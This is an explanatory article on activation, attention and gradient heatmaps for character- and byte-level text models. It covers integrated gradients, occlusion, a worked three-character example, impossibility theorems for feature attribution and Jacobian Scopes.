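# Saliency, attention and activation heatmaps for character-level text models

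## Background: how a model reads text and what a heatmap colours

A text heatmap colours each piece of a text by a score taken from a neural network that has processed the text. Researchers use these heatmaps to investigate, for example, why a network classified a film review as negative or why it predicted a particular next letter. The score can be the value of a single neuron (an activation map), a weight the network uses to mix information from different positions (an attention map), or a derivative of the network's output (a gradient map, which many papers call a saliency map).

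Most heatmap tools colour words or parts of words. A character-level model takes single characters as input, and a byte-level model takes the bytes that encode them. A heatmap for such a model has a cell for every letter, space and comma, so a person has to judge colours on pieces that mean little on their own.

### Words, tokens, characters and bytes

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a text into the units that the model takes as input. The table shows the sentence "The perplexing cat sat on the mat." split into four kinds of unit, with ␣ standing for a space. The second row is the output of one of OpenAI's tokenizers.

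| Unit | The sentence in that unit | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The · perplexing · cat · sat · on · the · mat | 7 |
| Subword tokens | The · ␣perplex · ing · ␣cat · ␣sat · ␣on · ␣the · ␣mat · . | 9 |
| Characters | T · h · e · ␣ · p · e · r and so on | 34 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 84 · 104 · 101 · 32 · 112 · 101 · 114 and so on | 34 |

The word count leaves out the spaces and the full stop, which the other counts include. Tokens often begin with a space, as the online guide *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) points out, so a tool that colours tokens gives the space and the letters after it the same colour.

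Subword tokens are frequent strings of characters that the tokenizer treats as single units. Engineers adopted them because a model with a fixed list of whole words has no entry for any other word. As *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) explains, such models usually map every unknown word to the same placeholder, so they can't tell those words apart. A subword tokenizer can build "doghouse" from "dog" and "house" even if its list lacks the whole word. These lists usually hold 30,000 to 300,000 entries, according to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The disadvantage is that the input no longer contains the spelling. The model receives the token "␣perplex" as one ID number, which doesn't show that the token contains an "x". Models learn some spelling during training, but Minixhofer and colleagues note that they still fall short on tasks that need it.

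The tokenizer determines where a text is cut into tokens. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) describe the byte count as a property of the text, and the token count and vocabulary size as properties of the tokenizer. In an example from the *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages, GPT-4's tokenizer splits a Russian sentence into 28 tokens, while GPT-5's splits it into 14. A token heatmap of that sentence would therefore have 28 cells with GPT-4's tokenizer and 14 with GPT-5's, regardless of how else the two models differ.

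Characters and bytes have the same count in the table only because the sentence is in plain English. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for a basic English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Chinese character. If the Russian "кот" replaces "cat", the sentence still has 34 characters but takes 37 bytes. With the Chinese "猫", it has 32 characters and 34 bytes, and a byte-level heatmap shows three cells for that character. Subword tokenizers can also split a character. OpenAI's tokenizers have worked on bytes since GPT-2, so a rare character may take several tokens, as the LessWrong post *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding* explains.

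Byte sequences are also long. Xue and colleagues measured an average of 4.1 bytes per token across the multilingual training text of mT5, a subword model from Google, with a range from 2.5 for Maltese to 9.0 for Khmer. A byte-level heatmap of a page therefore has about four times as many cells as a token-level one.

### Embeddings, recurrent networks and transformers

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first converts each unit of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The model looks up each embedding in a table with one row per vocabulary unit, and training adjusts the table's values along with the rest of the network. For a subword model this table is large. Xue and colleagues report that the table and its counterpart at the output hold about 66% of the parameters in mT5-Base. A byte-level model needs only 256 rows, one for each value a byte can take. The embedding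 of the word "hate" can carry much of the word's meaning, but the letter "h" has the same embedding in "hate" and "hope", so a character-level model has to distinguish the two words in later computation.

A recurrent network processes text one unit at a time. At each step, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state from the previous hidden state and the embedding of the new unit. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell and gates, which are learned controls on how much old information stays in the cell, how much new information enters it and how much passes to the rest of the network. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer gates and no separate memory cell.

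Researchers were training recurrent networks on characters before the current wave of deep learning. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces today's visualisations back to Jeffrey Elman, who trained recurrent networks on artificial sentences around 1990. Elman plotted his networks' activations over time and showed that a network trained to predict characters comes to represent words.

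A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, holds a vector for each position in the text and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers together. In each layer, a step called self-attention gives each position a set of weights over the positions it can draw on, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In a model that predicts the next unit, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Each layer has several sets of weights, called heads, which work in parallel. *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022) describes heads as a way to combine different kinds of information from different positions. After the first layer, the vector at the "x" in "perplexing" already contains information from other letters, so a later layer's attention weight on that position is not a weight on the "x"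 alone.

### What the three kinds of heatmap show

Suppose a character-level transformer has received "The perplexin" and gives a high probability to "g" as the next character.

An activation map shows the value of one chosen neuron at each of the 13 characters. Nothing in the map refers to "g". Belinkov and Glass print an example, with blue for negative values and red for positive ones, in which a person can see at a glance that a neuron tracks the position of words in a sentence. The map does not show whether the rest of the network uses the neuron.

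An attention map shows which positions the model draws information from as it processes the last one. Each head in each layer has its own map, so anyone making a heatmap has to select some maps or average them. Many people first saw the technique in a 2014 translation model by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues. In their map, which Belinkov and Glass reproduce, the grey level of each cell gives the weight between an English word and a French one, and the pattern clearly shows the reversed order of noun and adjective in the French for "European Economic Area".

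A gradient map is computed for one chosen output, here the score for "g". It shows where, among the 13 characters, a small change to a character's embedding would change that score the most. Choosing the score for "e" instead changes the gradient map but not the activation map or the attention map.

Feature saliency is the importance of input features in influencing the output, and attention gives similar information only under certain conditions. A position can receive a large attention weight and still have little effect on the output if the vector that arrives from it is small or if later layers discard it. The literature has often treated attention and saliency as closely related. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), a report on a 2018 workshop that defines saliency as above, describes attention as a way to extract similar information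 from inside the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that shows users a heatmap next to each prediction. The heatmap highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they rely on the system more when it is right, and their decisions improve. Yet the heatmaps are entirely unfaithful, because the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

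Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users performing better with an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. People also can't judge faithfulness by whether a heatmap looks right to them, because if they already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. This is a strong objection for character heatmaps, since a map that highlights only the ending "ing" looks sensible to anyone who knows English, whether or not the model treated those three letters as an ending. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring faithfulness by degrees. Every explanation simplifies the model, so anyone who searches hard enough will find an input on which it fails, and we learn little from a strict verdict of "unfaithful" about whether a method is good enough for a given task.

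### From pixels to word vectors

Gradient maps came to text from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a network's score for a class of object. In a linear model, the weights measure this influence directly. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given photograph, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass, which is also used in training, computes all of them. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues coloured the pixel by the largest in magnitude.

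They also tested whether the maps could find objects. Together with a segmentation step, the maps located objects in a 2013 competition with an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had trained only on class labels, without object locations. The maps therefore tend to fall on the object, but this doesn't show that the network relied on the coloured pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a more direct test, now known as occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes.

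Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't be changed by a small amount, so a derivative with respect to a word makes no sense until the word has become a vector. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, used word embeddings to solve this problem. Their network classified film reviews as positive or negative. To score the words in a review, they ran it through the network, treated the opposite of the predicted label as correct and computed the derivative of the resulting error with respect to each word. The size of the derivative was the word's score. They scored whole sentences with a related calculation and combined the top sentences into a summary of the review. Later that year, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, proposed checking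 such extracts by comparing a classifier's accuracy on the full documents with its accuracy on the extracted sentences alone.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) explicitly treated the word vector as the counterpart of the pixel. Their word vectors had 60 dimensions, so each word had 60 derivatives, compared with three for a pixel. They drew all the derivatives as a grid with one row per word. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in all three networks they tried: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and an LSTM that processes the sentence in both directions.

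For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the saliency in the simple recurrent network fell on "the plot is interesting" and hardly at all on the first clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it the second clause alone, it confidently labelled that clause positive, so the first clause must have decided the outcome for the full sentence. They took this as a limit of the method, because first derivatives only roughly approximate a unit's contribution and may fail where the network is strongly nonlinear.

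The same computation works on characters, with the character's embedding in the place of the word's.

### The return of characters

Subword tokens replaced characters in practice, and Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on them. Byte-level models have nonetheless grown quickly. Minixhofer and colleagues converted subword models of about 1 and 7 billion parameters into byte-level ones for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a model of 27 billion parameters.

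The clearest gain is in spelling. On CUTE, a benchmark that asks models to manipulate the letters and words of a text, Wang and colleagues' largest byte-level model scored 99.9%, compared with 80.8% for its subword counterpart. Zhang and colleagues' converted model rose from 75.2 to 84.0 on the same benchmark when it answered without extended reasoning, but it produces Chinese text at about a quarter of the original model's speed. Wang and colleagues also found that subword models still predict text better for a fixed amount of training computation.

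These models give people a practical reason to ask which letters a language model used, but some older displays do not suit them. Both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues work with an architecture in which only one layer in four computes ordinary attention, so an attention map leaves out three quarters of the layers.

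## What an activation, an attention weight and a gradient each measure

Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the embeddings of the n characters in a text, and let S be one number that the model computes from them, such as its score for "g" after "The perplexin". S is usually a logit, the score a model gives a possible next character before it converts all the scores into probabilities. Activation, attention and gradient maps each give every character a number, but only the formula for the gradient map contains S.

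### Activations

The activation of a unit is the number it outputs. A simple recurrent network computes the hidden state hᵢ at character i from the state before it:

hᵢ = tanh(W hᵢ₋₁ + U eᵢ + c)

W and U are matrices of learned weights, c is a list of learned constants, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. An activation map for unit j shows the j-th entry of hᵢ at every character. Since hᵢ depends on hᵢ₋₁, the colour on a character depends on all the text up to that point. A unit that switches on at an opening quotation mark and stays on would colour every letter of the quotation, even though only the quotation mark activated it.

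The sign of an activation has no fixed meaning. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights swaps red and blue in its map but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Some networks use ReLU instead of tanh, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU unit's map never shows the negative colour.

Li and colleagues plotted activations as well as gradients for their sentiment networks. They showed each phrase as a strip of 60 coloured bars, one for each entry of the network's final state. Adding "a lot" or "so much" to a phrase strengthened a few bars, and negating the phrase reversed a few others, though less clearly. They also followed the state word by word through two sentences with opposite sentiment. Many entries stayed close to zero, and the sentences differed in only a few entries. A map of one arbitrarily chosen entry may therefore show very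 little.

### Attention weights

In self-attention, the model multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The position that is collecting information also gets a query q. The dot product of the query and a key (multiply matching entries and add up the results) says how well they match, and a function called softmax turns the matches into weights:

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / [exp(q·k₁/√d) + … + exp(q·kₙ/√d)]

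where d is the number of entries in a key. The head then outputs the weighted sum α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

An attention map shows the weights αᵢ, which are all positive and add up to 1. A cell therefore cannot show that a character counted against the output, and it can only get darker if others get lighter. The formula for αᵢ does not include the values vᵢ, although they determine what each character adds to the sum.

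An attention map covers one step of the computation, whereas a gradient covers all of it, from the input embeddings to the output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) give this difference as one reason not to use attention to find the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. They don't object to studying attention for its own sake, for instance to learn what the different heads do.

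### Gradients: sensitivity and contribution

The gradient at character i is the list of derivatives of S with respect to the entries of that character's embedding, written gᵢ = ∂S/∂eᵢ. If each embedding eᵢ moves by a small amount Δᵢ, the output changes by approximately

g₁·Δ₁ + g₂·Δ₂ + … + gₙ·Δₙ

The simplest gradient map colours each character by the length of its gradient, ‖gᵢ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. This norm is the fastest rate at which S can change as eᵢ moves. It has no sign, because for every small move that raises S, the opposite move lowers it.

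Another common map colours each character by the dot product gᵢ·eᵢ, known as gradient×input. This score estimates how much the character's actual embedding adds to S or, if the score is negative, subtracts from it.

Bastings and Filippova, following Ancona and colleagues, distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. Gradient×input measures saliency, which is the effect of the input as it is. Many papers use "saliency" for every gradient map, so "contribution" is a clearer name for this effect. In the linear model S = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, the sensitivities are 3 and 1, so a sensitivity map highlights x₁. The contributions are 0 and 5, so x₁ adds nothing to the output.

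Both maps change with the chosen output. Li and colleagues trained a network to read a sentence and write it out again. They made a separate gradient map for each word it wrote, which showed a shift that one heatmap of the whole text would have hidden. When the network was about to write "hate", the map highlighted the area around "hate" in the input. For "boring", near the end, the map gave more weight to "plot" and "is", which the network had just written, than to "boring" in the input.

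The gradient also depends on whether S is a logit or a probability. If p is the probability of "g", its derivative with respect to the logit for "g" is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A gradient map of the probability therefore tends to fade when the model assigns one character a probability near 1, as character-level models often do in the middle of a word.

### Saturation, completeness and integrated gradients

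Saturation is the general name for this problem. An input can push an output so far that the output levels off, and then the gradient is close to zero even though the input was decisive. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient and gradient×input are both zero, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

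Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline b that stands for absent information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + t(e − b)) dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 points.

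The scores from integrated gradients satisfy a condition called completeness:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = S(e) − S(b)

The integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. This follows from the chain rule: at each point on the line from baseline to text, the output S changes at a rate equal to the sum of the characters' gradients multiplied by their distances, and adding up these rates along the line gives the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this property, completeness, as giving a score's size and sign their meaning. A score of 0.3 then stands for 0.3 of the change in output, which is not true of a gradient norm of 0.3.

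Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but each input's share depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input a score of ½. From (1, 0), they give 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both answers are correct because the scores measure changes from the baseline, and only x₂ changes from the second one. Common baselines for text are all-zero embeddings and a row of mask symbols.

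The attributions also depend on the path along which gradients are added up. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only methods that add up gradients along some path meet certain requirements, including completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats two interchangeable inputs alike. But a method that averages over several paths can meet the same requirements and give a different answer. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

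Gradient×input is a rough version of integrated gradients that uses a zero baseline and a single gradient, taken at the input. Sarpong and Commey list it as complete only for linear models. That is slightly too strict, because it is also complete for networks of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms, where doubling the input doubles the output. Language models don't have this property, so their gradient×input scores generally don't add up to the change in output from the baseline.

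Occlusion runs the model again without character i and takes the difference, S(e) − S(e without i). It needs no gradients. A full map takes n + 1 runs, as Bastings and Filippova note. The result depends on whether the program deletes the character, replaces it with another or sets its embedding to zero.

| Score for character i | Formula | Depends on the chosen output | Can be negative | Sum over the text |
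|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit j | j-th entry of hᵢ | No | In some networks | No fixed total |
| Attention weight | αᵢ | No | No | 1 |
| Gradient norm | ‖gᵢ‖ | Yes | No | No fixed total |
| Gradient×input | gᵢ·eᵢ | Yes | Yes | S(e) − S(0) in special cases |
| Integrated gradients | IGᵢ | Yes | Yes | S(e) − S(b) |
| Occlusion | S(e) − S(e without i) | Yes | Yes | No fixed total |

### An example with three characters

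A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much these scores can differ. It reads three characters and has one attention head. Each embedding has three entries. The first is the key, the second is the value, and the third does not affect the output.

| Character | Key | Value | Ignored entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | 3 |

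The query is 1 and each key has one entry, so the match for a character is just its key. Taking exponentials gives 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

S = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5

An embedding affects S through both its value and its key. The derivative of S with respect to a value is the attention weight αᵢ. The derivative with respect to a key is αᵢ(vᵢ − S), because a larger key draws weight away from the other characters, and this raises the output only if the character's own value is above the current output. The derivative with respect to the ignored entry is zero. The three gradients are therefore

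g₁ = (−0.3, 0.6, 0), g₂ = (0.45, 0.3, 0), g₃ = (−0.15, 0.1, 0)

Their lengths are 0.67, 0.54 and 0.18, so the gradient norm ranks the first character highest. Gradient×input multiplies each gradient by the embedding, entry by entry:

- First character: −0.3 × 1.79 + 0.6 × 0 ≈ −0.54
- Second character: 0.45 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 2 ≈ 1.09
- Third character: −0.15 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.10

Deleting one character at a time and recomputing the softmax over the other two provides a check on these estimates. Without the first character, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the output rises from 0.5 to 1.25, so the first character's contribution is 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75. Without the second, the output falls to −0.14, a contribution of 0.64. Without the third, it rises to 0.67, a contribution of −0.17.

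| Map | First | Second | Third | Strongest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the ignored unit | 0 | 0 | 3 | Third |
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | First |
| Gradient norm | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 | First |
| Gradient×input | −0.54 | 1.09 | −0.10 | Second |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.225 | 0.926 | −0.201 | Second |
| Deletion | −0.75 | 0.64 | −0.17 | First, as a negative |

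The activation map, the attention map and the gradient×input map each peak on a different character. The activation map peaks on the third character only because of a unit that does not affect the output.

The first character has the largest weight in the attention map, 60%, and a large effect on the output. It lowers the output, though most people would assume the opposite. Its value is zero, and it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to the second character, whose value is 2. Multiplying each attention weight by its value gives scores of 0, 0.6 and −0.1. These scores don't show the effect either, because they treat the weights as fixed, and the first character affects the output only by changing the weights.

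Gradient×input gets all three signs right but the order of the sizes wrong, because it gives its largest score to the second character when deleting the first has the largest effect. Its scores add up to about 0.46. Integrated gradients add up to exactly 0.5, the difference between the output and the baseline output of zero. Deletion effects need not add up to any fixed total, and here they add up to −0.27.

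The contributions also depend on how the program removes a character. If it sets the character's embedding to zero instead of deleting it, the contributions become −0.5, 0.625 and −0.1, and the second character's is the strongest. A character with a zero embedding still receives a share of the attention, while a deleted character receives none. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both methods define absence, baseline and path in the same way. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

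The example also shows that both scores depend on how the model stores its embeddings. If the table holds every value multiplied by 10 and the model divides by 10 before using it, the output for every text stays the same, and so does gradient×input. But the gradient norms become about 0.31, 0.45 and 0.15, so the second character now ranks highest. If the table instead holds every value plus 1 and the model subtracts 1 before using it, the gradient norms keep their original values, but the first character's gradient×input score changes from −0.54 to 0.06. This happens because gradient×input uses zero as its reference point, and nothing in training makes the all-zero embedding represent an absent character.

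Trained models show similar disagreements. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compared seven ways of colouring the words of one sentence, using a sentiment classifier with a single attention layer that averages the outputs of several heads. All seven maps marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only the two attention maps, one taking the average over the heads and the other the maximum, ranked "popular" highest. Only gradient×input and LIME showed a word as counting against a positive verdict. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the text and fits a linear model to the results.

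Lopardo and colleagues derive formulas for the gradient and LIME scores in this architecture and argue that both methods give more useful information than the attention weights alone. Their proofs cover only one-layer models.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Completeness does not guarantee that the scores describe the model's behaviour. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the use of attribution scores to infer how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. They proved that, for this purpose, scores from methods that are both complete and linear may be no better than a random guess.

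When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages over subsets of features.

Two functions of one variable show the core of the argument. Let f(x) = x, and let h(x) be 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both functions are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. Increasing x from 1 raises f and lowers h, but someone who sees only the score can't tell which function produced it. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because either function can be one feature's part of a larger model.

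The main theorem puts this in terms of a test. A user sees the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Let P be the probability that the user correctly answers "rising", taken for the least favourable model that is rising, and let Q be the same for "falling". Then

P + Q ≤ 1

for every complete and linear method and every rule the user might follow. Tossing a coin gives P = Q = 0.5 and already reaches this limit.

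The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain, for any behaviour near x, models that behave that way there and consist of just two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. For text, the features are the entries of the embeddings, which are mathematically continuous even though real characters occupy only a few points in the embedding space. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so it still applies when the scores are summed over a character's embedding.

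This is a worst-case result, and training could in principle rule out the models that cause the problem. So Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They retrained each network ten times and checked whether the scores could predict the effect of small changes to single features. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance. The study didn't include text, so how often the problem occurs in language models still needs to be tested.

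Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, any complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. A score of zero is equally unreliable evidence of no effect. They quote a study of clinical trials that took near-zero scores to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to patients' survival, which the scores alone can't establish.

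The theorem limits what a person can conclude from attribution scores, and integrated gradients satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe it too broadly when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) simplifies it to a statement about models with many linear pieces, although two pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough. The same paper gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions, showing that separate scores for each feature fail even with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. The letters of "not" are such a group, because no single letter carries the negation.

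The theorem does not cover plain gradients, attention weights or activations, because none of them is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients always correctly indicate whether the output reacts to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For linear models, the standard methods all recover the behaviour correctly. Attention weights and activations have no comparable guarantee, and both mislead in the three-character example.

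The remaining option is to run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user can find out whether a feature matters by testing enough of its values, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant change more than 90% of the time, with no false positives.

Byte-level models suit this approach unusually well because each position has only 255 alternatives. For the 34-byte sentence "The perplexing cat sat on the mat.", 8,670 runs cover every possible replacement of a single byte, while covering every replacement of two bytes would take about 36 million. Exhaustive testing can therefore determine what each byte does by itself, but it soon becomes impractical for letters that act together.

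### Jacobian Scopes: choosing what to explain

Gradient maps usually explain a single logit, yet a language model predicts a probability for every possible next unit. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, extended the gradient norm to other properties of the prediction. Let y be the vector at the last position after the final layer, from which the model computes all its logits as z = My, where M is a learned matrix. The Jacobian Jᵢ = ∂y/∂eᵢ contains the derivative of every entry of y with respect to every entry of eᵢ. To explain one property of the prediction, the user picks a direction u in the space of y and computes

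Influenceᵢ = ‖uᵀJᵢ‖

This is the gradient norm of the number u·y, with u held fixed. One backward pass gives the scores for the whole text, without computing the full Jacobian.

Liu and colleagues propose three directions. Semantic Scope uses the row of M for a chosen next token, which gives the ordinary gradient norm of that token's logit. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y, so it measures how sensitive the length of y is. A longer y spreads the logits further apart and makes the model more confident.

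Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole predicted distribution the most. The obvious alternative would be to measure how far the distribution moves and take the gradient of that distance. But the distance is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero, so its gradient is zero for every token. Fisher Scope avoids this by using the curvature of the distance, which the model's probabilities p determine directly:

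F = Mᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)M

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The chosen direction is the leading eigenvector of F, along which the curvature is greatest.

After "The perplexin", a character-level model has one obvious continuation, so it makes sense to explain the logit for "g". But dozens of letters could follow "The ", and choosing one to map would be arbitrary. Fisher Scope is designed for cases like this. Its map doesn't depend on a chosen character, but it does depend on the prediction, unlike an attention map.

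Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six language models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the last word of a passage or continue a translation from German. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the better of Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope significantly outperformed the better of gradient×input and integrated gradients. Of the remaining two, one was inconclusive and integrated gradients performed better in the other.

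The differences between the gradient methods were often small. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the last-word task, where a more negative summary score is better, random tokens scored −0.26, integrated gradients −1.19, gradient×input −1.28, Semantic Scope −1.30 and the other two Scopes −1.32. Using any of the gradient methods gave most of the improvement over random tokens.

Integrated gradients did far better than chance here. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which concern small changes near the input. This test instead replaces tokens with zeros, which is much closer to the comparison that integrated gradients make with a baseline. A method can be useful for predicting the effect of removing a token and still be unreliable about the effect of changing it slightly.

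All six models read subword tokens, so the ranking may not hold for characters. Zeroing a token also removes more meaning than zeroing one letter. The Scopes are still first-order approximations of the network, so saturation can still make them inaccurate. Liu and colleagues also found raised scores on the earliest tokens of a random number series, where the early values should matter little. They attribute this to attention sinks, which occur when transformers put large attention weights on the first tokens regardless of what those tokens are. Gradients pass through the attention layers, so these patterns can also affect a gradient heatmap.

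## What changes when the unit is a character

The formulas for activation, attention and gradient maps need only one vector per unit, so they work on characters unchanged. But a text has several times as many characters as tokens, and each character means much less by itself. These differences affect almost every step of making a heatmap.

### Length and cost

An English text of 250 subword tokens has roughly 1,000 characters. An attention map has a cell for every pair of positions, so one head produces 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells for the tokens and 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 for the characters, 16 times as many. Each position's weights still add up to 1, so the average weight falls from 0.004 to 0.001. A colour scale that suits the token map would leave the character map almost blank.

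An occlusion map needs 251 runs for the tokens and 1,001 for the characters. Each character run also covers four times as many positions, so the total work grows at least 16-fold. Shapley value sampling tries only a random sample of the orders in which the units can be switched on, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. Even with ten orders, it needs more runs than occlusion, about 2,500 for the tokens and 10,000 for the characters.

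A gradient map still takes a single backward pass, although a longer one. This makes gradients attractive for character-level models, where the alternatives soon become slow.

Computation increases further when a model writes text, because it makes a new prediction at every step. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a matrix with a score for every pair of input and output units. For a 25-token answer to a 250-token prompt, the matrix has 6,250 cells. If the same texts are split into characters, it has about 100,000. Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining neural networks, plots such a matrix with 1.3 inches of width per input unit, according to its source code. A 1,000-character prompt would therefore produce a figure 33 metres wide.

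Occluding whole words first, and then single letters only in the words that mattered, reduces the number of runs. A text of 1,000 characters has about 170 words, so this takes about 170 runs plus around 50 for the letters of the top ten words. The shortcut fails if two words are redundant. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either one may change the model's output little, and the method would then skip the letters of both.

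### From letter scores to word scores

People usually want to know which words mattered, so a tool has to combine the letter scores into word scores. Suppose a heatmap of "not extraordinarily bad" scores the letters of "not" at 0.30, −0.10 and −0.20, each of the 15 letters of "extraordinarily" at 0.04, and the letters of "bad" at 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05.

| Word | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Absolute sum |
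|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| extraordinarily | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| bad | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The sum ranks "extraordinarily" above "bad", while the mean and the maximum rank "bad" higher. The letter scores in "not" cancel in the sum and the mean, so the word appears to have no effect. The maximum and the absolute sum give it a nonzero score but don't show that its letters' scores had opposite signs.

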